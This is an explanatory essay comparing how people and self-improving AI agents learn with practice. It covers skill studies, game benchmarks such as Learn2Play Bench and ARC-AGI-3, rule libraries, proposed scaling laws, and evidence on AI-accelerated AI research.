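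A new method can also raise what looks like a fixed limit. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. *Skilled Memory* reports that a man known as SF increased this number from 7 to about 80 with more than 250 hours of practice over two years. SF was a runner, and he remembered groups of digits as race times. The method depended on his knowledge of running, which would not have helped him remember letters in the same way. This single case shows that such an improvement is possible, but not how many people could achieve it.

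### Stored patterns and numbers of cases

In none of these experiments did researchers count what a person had learned, as they can with an agent's rules. The closest human equivalent is an estimate of how many patterns chess masters recognise. In *A Simulation of Memory for Chess Positions*, Simon and Gilmartin (1973) described a program that stored common arrangements of pieces and used them to reconstruct positions presented briefly. They compared its recall with human players' recall and estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later simulations by Gobet and Simon used around 300,000.

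The estimates vary so much partly because the first program stored only a few hundred patterns, and researchers extrapolated the rest. If a master has studied chess for 10,000 hours, the estimates imply an average of 1 to 30 new patterns an hour. This average does not show whether the master learned fewer patterns per hour later on. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how many patterns the same player knew at several points in a career.

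Studies of doctors reading medical images measure practice in cases instead of hours. Boutis, Pecaric and colleagues (2010), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Model Changes in Serial Learning of Radiological Image Interpretation*, had 46 people, from medical students to senior radiologists, each read 234 sets of ankle X-rays. For each case, they judged whether the ankle was normal, marked any injury and immediately saw the correct reading, much like the doctor agent in Agent Hospital. The 38 students and trainees steadily improved at telling normal ankles from abnormal ones. The eight senior doctors started out better and stayed at about the same level.

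The senior doctors may still have been learning, even though their curve was flat. Newell and Rosenbloom's general version of the power law accounts for earlier practice by replacing N with N + P, where P is the number of cases a person has already seen. If errors shrink as (N + P)^(−0.4), a student who starts with 20 cases would make 64% fewer errors after another 234, while a doctor who starts with 5,000 would make 2% fewer. No study with eight senior doctors could detect a 2% change, so showing whether experts are still learning can take a much longer test than beginners need.

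### How much deliberate practice explains

People often improve little from experience alone. Ericsson (2006) distinguishes experience from deliberate practice, in which people repeat exercises designed to improve a specific part of their performance, and get feedback. In his view, most people stop improving once they are good enough for everyday purposes and the skill has become automatic. Future experts avoid this by constantly working on things they cannot yet do. On this account, many people plateau because of how they practise, not because they have reached the limit of their ability.

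Other psychologists doubt that deliberate practice explains as much as Ericsson claimed. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the results of many studies. Differences in the amount of practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted activities that did not meet his definition, such as ordinary work experience.

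Ericsson's objection is strongest for the professions, where few people do exercises designed by a teacher and researchers have trouble measuring performance. It is less convincing for music and chess, where organised practice is common but still explained only about a quarter of the differences in performance. These percentages describe differences between people, not how much each person gains from practising. If every violinist in an orchestra had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none could have joined without it.

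## People and agents compared

People and agents both improve more slowly as they practice, but most of the evidence comes from studies that gave them different tasks. A few experiments from 2026 gave both the same games. The most detailed, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), used 20 new text games with unfamiliar hidden rules, so that players could not rely on what they already knew. In one game, an office worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing.

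### Students and agents in twenty new games

A player reads a description of the situation, chooses an action from a list and reads what happens. An episode is one complete play of a game, after which the program computes a score and the player starts again. The five hardest games run for ten episodes and the other fifteen for five. Every episode is identical in half of the games, while in the rest the characters, objects or layout change but the rules stay the same.

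Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. They were paid, with a bonus for the highest scores, and could not use AI tools or write code. Each agent played every game in three runs and started each run with no memory of the others.

Scores are on a scale where 100 is the best possible result or an estimate of it. The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits a player's scores, in points per episode. A player who scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 has a slope of 10, and so does a player who scores 20, 44, 54, 60 and 62, although the second player has almost stopped improving. The benchmark also subtracts the average score in the first few episodes from the average in the last few, which gives 30 and 29 for these two players. Both measures show how much a player improved, but not whether the improvement slowed.

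| Player | Best score | Average score | Late minus early | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
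| Claude Opus 5 with ReasoningBank | 60.2 | 45.3 | 12.3 | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 5 without memory between episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that let a model use files, run code and decide for itself when to look at earlier results.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best human players reached a higher peak score, 84.3, than any agent. That figure combines the best record from each of 20 games, each chosen from more than 20 people, and no single student achieved it. An agent's score, by contrast, is the average of its three runs. Choosing the best of Claude Code's three runs in each game would also raise its score, which is only 2.5 points below the human figure.

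The average student did worse than every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. Opus 5 scored higher on average than the students even without memory between episodes, so part of the agents' lead comes from playing single episodes well. The average student's learning slope was about the same as that of Opus 5 using ReasoningBank, which writes lessons after each episode. Opus 5 in Claude Code improved more than twice as fast.

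### Trying new strategies

Li and colleagues suggest that the best students did well because they tried more varied strategies. In the games that never change, they measured how similar a player's sequence of actions was from one episode to the next, on a scale where 1 means identical. The three best students in each game averaged 0.54, and Opus 5 with six simple memory methods averaged 0.66. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and the agents did so 22% of the time.

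The difference in similarity is based on 150 pairs of human episodes and 918 pairs of agent episodes. The difference in recovery is much less certain, because the students' figure comes from only 39 drops. Even if all the drops were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time. The recovery comparison also uses students chosen for their high peaks, which makes new personal bests more likely, and it leaves out Claude Code and OpenCode, the strongest agents.

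A rule can stop an agent from exploring, as happened in GemForge, a game in which players fuse gems into more valuable ones. An agent running on Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes, tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions for the fifth episode prohibited fusing any gems of the second or third tier, including combinations it had never tried. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. On a plot, these scores look like those of an agent with little left to discover. The rule did not cause the plateau, which began earlier, but it ruled out the experiments that could have ended it.

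Keeping complete records avoids this problem because the agent can reconsider the evidence. On all four measures, an agent using the model Kimi K3 that reread its earlier episodes beat every method that condensed them into lessons, workflows or new instructions. With Opus 5, two of those methods reached higher peaks than rereading did, so the advantage of rereading depends on the model.

People also stopped exploring. In Model Auditor, players test an unfamiliar machine and then predict its output. The two best students ran 40 and 17 tests in the first episode and none in the last. Agents did better in this game, partly by writing programs to work out the rules, which the students were not allowed to do.

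### Changed details

Li and colleagues also tested whether surface changes slow learning when the rules stay the same. They had agents play a second version of the ten games whose details vary, with every episode identical. Claude Sonnet 5's slope was 4.90 with identical episodes and 2.23 with changing ones. Opus 5 slowed much less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow. GPT-5.6 Sol's slope fell by half in OpenCode but rose slightly in Codex, OpenAI's own program for running it, so the slowdown depends on more than the model.

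A typical mistake occurs in Poisoner, where the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes. In three of five episodes, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, even though the menu changed and the king had accepted some first dishes and rejected others. The students did not play the version with identical episodes, so the experiment cannot show whether changed details also slow people.

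### Strategy games and first attempts

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared people and agents over more repetitions. Thirty-two people played at least 11 rounds of one of three games: four in a row, a small version of Othello, or a game about building walls to trap a cat. The researchers judged every move using search programs and similar measures. Beginners tend to make the obvious move, such as flipping as many discs as possible in Othello, even when it hurts them later.

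The typical human player improved within the first ten rounds. All 12 people who played Four in a Row came to match a strong computer player's moves more often, and all nine who played the cat game got better at cutting off escape routes. Four kinds of self-improving agent played 128 rounds each, and they improved at times but did not keep their gains.

ReasoningBank and EvoTest were among these four, and both produced some improvement in the Learn2Play games. The difference may come from the kind of knowledge involved. An agent can write down in one sentence that stealing lunches leads to promotion, but judging a position in Othello takes skill that is hard to write down. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three games and the two studies may also differ in their base models.

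ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns a new game at the first attempt. The player sees coloured grids and is not told the rules or the goal. The score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the player needed, with the result squared and capped at 115%. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, technical report, 2026).

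The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within months. The top score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its earlier reasoning. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard software at 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with preserved reasoning.

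The human benchmark is less demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public and calls every game solvable by people because at least two of them beat each one. On the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The best agents now learn these games in fewer actions than a typical person does. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the metric ignores thinking time, so an agent can reason at length before each move without penalty. Each person also had only one attempt at a game, so these data cannot show how quickly people's progress would slow with practice.

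### What a count of patients leaves out

The *Agent Hospital* paper equates treating 10,000 simulated patients with more than two years of a doctor's work, or about 20 patients per working day. That rate is reasonable, but the number of patients is a poor measure of how much either the agent or a human doctor can learn.

Unlike the simulated doctor, a human doctor often gets no feedback. If she learns the correct diagnosis for only one patient in ten, 10,000 patients give her 1,000 lessons. People can learn from far fewer cases when they get feedback on every one, as the trainees who read ankle X-rays did.

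Human doctors see more variety than the 24 combinations of disease and severity in the first version of the simulated hospital. They also have to take a history, notice signs that nobody has written down, and see whether a treatment works over the following weeks, while the simulated doctor uses a prepared record to choose between options. But before its first patient, the simulated doctor's base model had almost certainly been trained on more medical text than any doctor reads in a lifetime. The comparison therefore doesn't consistently favour either side, and "two years of experience" describes only how long the cases would take a person.

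### Similar curves from different measurements

Human practice curves mostly measure speed, while the agents' curves measure accuracy or the number of rules. A packer can get faster at sealing boxes without learning any new rule, and an agent that learns a new rule may take longer on each case because it has more text to read.

The learning curves of people and agents would both flatten even if the two learned quite differently, because accuracy and speed have limits and any learner meets common situations before rare ones. The shared shape is therefore better evidence that their environments are similar than that they learn in similar ways.

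A stronger test would give people and agents the same feedback over hundreds of varied cases, score them in the same units, and show which types of case each still gets wrong. *Learn2Play Bench* scores both in the same units, but five or ten episodes are too few to compare how their learning curves level off.

### From written rules to automatic skill

Agents with fixed weights cannot turn their rules into automatic skill as people do, so they need another way to apply them. Guo and colleagues found that their agents often wrote down sensible principles, such as checking for threats, but did not apply them as checks before every move. Because this finding comes from reading the game records, it establishes that the fault recurs but not how much of the gap it explains.

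Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Compression Spectrum*, offer a wider survey. They rank stored knowledge by how much it condenses the original record:

| Form of knowledge | Example | How much shorter than the record |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of an event | The user asked for third-quarter revenue and preferred a table | 5 to 20 times |
| Procedure | Confirm the source, choose a tool, present the result, verify it | 50 to 500 times |
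| General rule | Always check computed results against the source data | More than 1,000 times |

Zhang and colleagues sorted more than 20 systems and found that each stores its knowledge in forms its designers fixed in advance. None could decide to combine several procedures into a general rule when it had enough evidence, or to replace a rule with something more specific when the rule proved too abstract. In people, by contrast, they say knowledge moves both ways between rules and procedures.

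The survey makes a useful observation about agents but overstates the contrast with people. The theory it cites, by Fitts and Posner, explains only how deliberate rules become automatic, not the reverse. The survey also reports finding no system that automatically draws general rules from experience. But Tuning-free rule accumulation had produced written rules from mistakes in 2023, and Agent Hospital did so in 2024, though many of these rules are so narrow that they might count as procedures under the survey's classification.

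Some later systems cover part of the gap. Schema, which Zeng and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3, writes its current understanding of a game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, uses it to plan, and revises it when a prediction fails. It scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% with the official software. Schema arguably moves knowledge in both directions, from an idea about the rules to a working procedure and back, but only within one game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry from December 2026 that keeps confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Storing both rules and scripts is useful, but it doesn't by itself convert one into the other as evidence accumulates.

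Code is probably the closest thing these agents have to an automatic skill, since it runs without the model reinterpreting a rule. The learning curve still differs from that of human skill, because a person gets faster with each repetition, while a program takes as long on its thousandth run as on its first unless someone rewrites it.

### Choosing what to practise

When learners choose what to practise, their choices can unintentionally determine where their improvement levels off. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares five models from 2025 with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions required two or four ingredients in the right order. On each of 144 turns, players chose a potion, tried a recipe and learned whether it worked. They then took a surprise test on all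 six.

People spread their practice almost evenly over the potions. They used a correct recipe in 40% of practice turns and 64% of test questions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during practice but did much worse on the test than in practice, because they tended to repeat recipes they had already found. If an agent brews the same potion every time, its practice success rate soon levels off near 100%, even though it hasn't learned the other five recipes.

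Nobody had told the players to learn every recipe, so repeating a successful one was not a mistake in itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people did and got nearly everything right on the test. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and asking it to think step by step reduced its drop. The habit of repeating successful recipes therefore seems to depend on the model and its settings.

### Abstraction and forgetting

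The surprise test also included two new potions whose recipes players could infer from the others. People got 15% of these right on average. Most models did worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the human result. These results and the small effect of changed details on Opus 5 suggest that broad abstraction is difficult for both people and agents, and that the best agents are not clearly behind people.

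People and agents differ more in how they forget. People lose skills they do not use, and many players in the potion game went back over recipes they had already learned, as if to keep them in mind. The rules an agent writes down do not fade, but it can lose whatever its notes leave out.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and 70.3% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, with the same weights in both cases. In July, OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6's score by retaining its reasoning and condensing long histories, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An engineer can therefore reduce an agent's forgetting by changing a setting, which isn't possible with people.

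### Sharing lessons

An agent can copy another's entire rule library at once, and in FLEX and EMR, models did better with libraries that other models had written. A new shop clerk can read a colleague's notes in an hour but needs practice to apply them quickly. Copied rules may still be bad, though. In one benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, procedures selected by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures that the models wrote for themselves did not raise it.

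Agents can also gather experience in parallel. If 100 agents each handle 100 of the online shop's requests from the heavy-tailed mix, each meets about 13 types. If they pool their cases, they have 10,000 requests and about 138 types. Every agent can then use a library roughly ten times as large as its own, but the group needed a hundred times as many cases to build it. Sharing lets every agent cover more types sooner, but the next new type is as rare for the group as for a single agent with the same 10,000 cases.

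## What the curves imply for agents that improve themselves

Most of the rule curves plot progress against the number of cases, not time, so their diminishing returns don't show that self-improving agents will soon stall. An agent that learns less from each new case can still improve at a steady or even rising pace if it handles more cases every month.

### Returns per case and returns per month

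In the square-root example, the online shop's agent knows about 1.38·√n types of return request after n requests. Suppose the total number of requests doubles every three months. It then quadruples every six months, and the library doubles:

| Month | Requests so far | Rules | Chance that the next request needs a new rule | New rules per month at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 14 | 6.9% | 1.6 |
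| 6 | 400 | 28 | 3.5% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 55 | 1.7% | 6.4 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 221 | 0.4% | 26 |

Over two years, the yield per request falls by a factor of 16 while the number of new rules per month rises by the same factor. The same library shows strongly diminishing returns when plotted against requests and exponential growth when plotted against months.

This growth depends on the supply of cases. The number of goods that the shop's customers send back will not double every quarter for long. An agent that practises on simulated cases could keep doubling its supply for as long as its developers pay for the computing.

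More cases don't help once the agent has seen every type. If the shop receives only 200 equally common types, the same agent knows 79 of them at the start, 173 after six months and nearly all after a year. If each type is half as common as the one before, every doubling of requests adds one type, so the agent gains one rule per quarter.

Validation can also limit how fast the library grows. If a person has to approve every rule, as in Google Cloud's Agent Gym, and has time for ten a month, the agent reaches that limit after 16 months, and its library then grows by at most ten rules a month. Automatic testing is less limiting if each test takes a fixed amount of work, because the number of tests doubles only every six months. But if the agent has to check each new rule against every stored one, the work per month doubles every three months, as fast as the requests.

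Late rules also add less coverage. At the start, 1.6 new rules a month raise coverage by 0.8 percentage points a month. Two years later, 26 new rules a month raise it by 0.05 points. By then, progress has almost stopped for a shop that cares about the share of requests its agent gets right. A shop that counts correctly handled requests would still value late rules, because each gets about as much use in its first month as an early rule did. Late rules cover rarer types of request, but there are many more requests.

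### Choosing cases instead of waiting for them

An agent that can pick its practice cases doesn't have to wait for rare types to turn up. Novikov derives the best mix for a learner that masters a type the first time it sees it. Let p_k be the share of type k in the agent's later work, π_k its share in practice, and D the number of practice cases. Expected coverage is then

**1 − Σ p_k (1 − π_k)^D**

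Slightly more practice on type k raises coverage in proportion to p_k(1 − π_k)^(D−1). In the best mix, this quantity is the same for every type the agent practises, since otherwise it could gain by shifting practice from one type to another. With K types, this gives

**π_k = 1 − (K − 1)·p_k^(−a) / Σ p_j^(−a), where a = 1/(D − 1)**

If a share comes out negative, the developers drop the rarest type and calculate again. For the earlier example of four situations, which make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of later work, the results are:

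| Practice cases | Best shares of practice | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 33.2%, 29.3%, 23.7%, 13.8% | 96.0% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 99.8% |

When an agent can practice only a little, it should ignore rare situations entirely. Novikov notes that this contradicts the common habit of including at least a few examples of everything. But the formula treats all failures as equally serious. If the rarest situation is a leaking battery, the developers should multiply its frequency by how serious a failure would be. Ignoring rare situations also stops being optimal if the agent forgets, because it then needs to repeat them regularly.

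In this small example, the best mix beats copying the later work or practising everything equally, whichever is better, by at most four points. Choosing what to practise could help much more when there are many rare types. If the shop's agent could ask for an example of any type, it would learn the 138 most common types from 138 examples instead of about 10,000. After 100 chosen examples, it would lack a rule for 0.6% of later requests instead of 6.9%. These figures are an upper bound on the benefit, since the agent would need a list of all types in order of frequency. Novikov's result is also a theorem about an idealised learner and isn't backed by any experiment on agents.

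### Pooling experience

For a group, Novikov's model gives the chance that at least one member, or every member, has mastered the next case. If ten agents each handle 100 of the shop's requests, each can then deal with about 93% of later requests. At least one of the ten has a rule for 98% of requests, but all ten have one for only 87%. If they share their rules, every agent can deal with 98%.

In FLEX, models benefited from one another's libraries. But a group of agents needs as many cases in total as a single agent would, so pooling improves returns per month but not per case.

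The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes 16 robots that pooled their own attempts and people's corrections to train one shared model. Success rates reached 95% across eight tasks, including restocking groceries. Without a comparison with robots that learned separately, this result doesn't show how much the pooling contributed. The survey also describes a team of agents that stored a result in shared memory only if it was likely to help the others. The agents duplicated less work without losing accuracy.

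### Moving rules into the weights

Developers can also train the model on what it has learned, so it no longer has to read every lesson. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) combines this training with a rule library in a method called JERP. The agent attempts each task eight times with its best-rated rules in the prompt, and JERP uses the attempts twice.

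The first use is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, and training makes the successful actions more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

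A second language model, whose weights stay fixed, then compares the attempts with earlier successes and edits the rules by adding, rewriting, merging or re-rating them. Rules with low ratings drop out. This step can still yield a lesson when all eight attempts fail.

| Method | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Written reflections, fixed weights | 21.8% | 21.9% |
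| GRPO without rules | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| JERP | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Training the weights accounted for most of the improvement, and the rules added another 4 to 8 points. The rules helped most with chores that require cleaning an object before putting it away (65.4% with them, 50.7% without), but GRPO alone did better on the simplest ones.

When Ye and Yu stopped updating the rules after the initial stage, the agent improved more slowly. Rules written for an early version of a model apparently lose some of their value as the model changes. Ye and Yu also believe that the model gradually absorbs stable behaviour into its weights. To show this, they would have to remove the rules after training and check whether the agent still follows them, which they did not do in their experiments.

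Weights can also hold only a limited number of edits. According to figures collected in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, successive edits to facts in a model's weights start to damage the model after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits with one method and about 1,400 with another. A method that keeps its edits in a separate set of weights still worked after 3,000. The survey recommends moving only patterns that have repeatedly proved reliable into the weights and leaving fast-changing facts in text. The shop's rule about its longer return period in December should therefore stay in the library, where the agent can easily delete it.

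### Replacing the base model

A new base model can improve an agent more than many additional rules can. In EdgeBench, the points that the best models gained in two hours doubled about every three months. A plateau measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to how well the same agent will do with the next one.

A better model may also need fewer rules. In an experiment described in the survey, researchers attached the same small memory module to models of different sizes and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The module lowered perplexity by 10.2 for a model with 0.5 billion weights but by only 2.4 for one with 72 billion. But the small model with the module had lower perplexity (4.1) than the large one without it (5.9). In Agent Hospital, the stored cases and rules also helped GPT-3.5 far more than GPT-4o.

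After a model upgrade, an agent can learn much less from each case simply because the new model makes fewer mistakes. Some rules will remain necessary however good the model is, because they depend on facts that public training text doesn't contain, such as a particular shop's refusal to take back opened headphones.

### Two proposed scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas for how performance depends on resources. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a Memory Scaling Law for agents with fixed weights. It has four resources: experience, storage space, the amount of stored text an agent can read per task, and the computing spent on writing and maintaining its memory. If x_j is the amount of resource j relative to a reference amount, then

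**excess error ≈ the largest of the four terms a_j·x_j^(−α_j)**

Excess error is the part of the error that more resources could remove. Each resource has its own term, and only the largest term counts because the scarcest resource limits the agent. Suppose the experience term is 0.3 and the storage term is 0.2. More experience reduces the error until the experience term reaches 0.2, where the curve flattens. More storage would let the error fall again. On this account, a plateau may mean that the agent lacks a resource other than experience.

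The evidence so far supports only parts of this idea. In one experiment, a model answered questions about long conversations. Letting it read 2,048 tokens instead of 512 raised its score by 3.8 points when it had stored the full history, but by 0.9 points when it had stored an eighth of it. Storage and reading therefore depend on each other. But recalling conversations is different from learning rules, and the curves that illustrate the law use made-up values, and its exponents are still unknown.

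The formula poorly fits the results of an experiment in which an agent accumulated experience. The agent, which used the memory system Mem0, worked through training dialogues and answered the same 50 questions at intervals. Compared with the same agent after a memory reset, it scored 7.1 points higher after 64 dialogues, 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 points lower after 256. Its memory filled less than half of the allowed space, so a lack of storage cannot explain the decline.

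In the formula, more experience never increases the error. The law describes the best possible way to manage a memory, and Mem0 may be far from it, so the decline doesn't refute the law. But this makes the law hard to refute, since its supporters can blame any bad result on bad management.

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, propose a similar hypothesis for robots. Their robot keeps its models' weights fixed and turns a few human demonstrations into reusable skills, each with a goal, conditions for use and a test of success. As it gains effective experience X, they expect both its errors and its need for teaching to fall:

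**error on future tasks = E∞ + A·X^(−α)**

**teaching needed for a new task = D∞ + B·X^(−β)**

E∞ and D∞ are the levels below which error and teaching cannot fall. To calculate X, Nie and colleagues give each past episode a weight between 0 and 1, based on how reliable it is, what it adds, and whether the robot can still find and use it. This makes more sense than counting episodes, because the robot may learn almost nothing from a hundred near-identical ones. But weighting could also make the hypothesis circular, since a robot that stops improving might just have stopped gaining "effective" experience. To guard against this, they fix the scoring rule in advance and exclude the results of future tasks from it.

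They propose to test the hypothesis by holding the models fixed while X grows and measuring errors and teaching time, but their experiments measure other things. The robot succeeded in 99.9% of trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In a pilot with two tasks, it succeeded in none of six trials with a library of six skills, and in four of six after they added two more skills. If the new skills had made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all four successes came from the trials with the larger library. The pilot is reasonable evidence that adding skills can help, but two library sizes are too few to establish a curve.

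Nie and colleagues expect the need for teaching to fall, but in Zhang's software projects each task came to need a person's approval for more proposed changes. Although that is a different kind of work, it shows that experience does not automatically make an agent less dependent on people.

Both proposals assume diminishing returns per unit of experience. Neither includes time as a variable, so neither can predict whether an agent's progress will speed up or slow down from month to month.

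### AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its own successors. Adding rules to an agent's library is much narrower, because the underlying model stays the same. An AI system that does research can improve training data, algorithms and the next model's weights. Researchers usually hold all of these fixed when they measure rule curves, so the curves are very weak evidence about how fast such research will go.

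The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

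Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons METR gives for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

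*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears much more directly on self-improvement than any rule curve does. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

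Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in an October assessment of its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing and investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recovery, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on measurements, though the situation may have changed in between.

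When coding gets faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the pace of research. Progress then depends on the remaining work, such as deciding which experiment to run.

AI is improving less reliably at that work than at coding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks, most of them involving software, by how long they take skilled people. They found that the length of task models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

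The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the remaining obstacles to be overcome soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers is likely to arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Because the forecast relies on such estimates, it does not independently support them and will be wrong if they are wrong.

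### Whether ideas get harder to find

Human research can also have diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell sharply, but chips kept improving at much the same pace because the industry kept adding researchers. The shop's library likewise grows at a steady pace when the number of requests keeps doubling.

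A simple formula describes the race between effort and difficulty. Let A be the level of technology, R the research effort, and c, λ and β positive constants:

**growth rate of A = c·R^λ / A^β**

λ shows how much additional effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant, growth slows as A rises. If AI does the research and effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate changes as A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller.

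The shop's square-root library follows this formula with λ = 1 and β = 2, where A is the number of rules and R the number of requests per month. If an agent with twice as many rules could take on twice as many requests a month, its library would grow by a constant number of rules per month. The library would grow exponentially only if monthly requests rose in proportion to the square of its size.

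These values follow from how common each type of return request is, so they don't carry over to AI research, where both constants are uncertain. If METR's estimate is right, research effort at Anthropic recently grew more than fast enough to offset any increase in difficulty. But the estimate covers one company for about a year, and some of the effort came from people and additional computing. This is too little evidence to tell whether λ exceeds β when AI supplies most of the effort.
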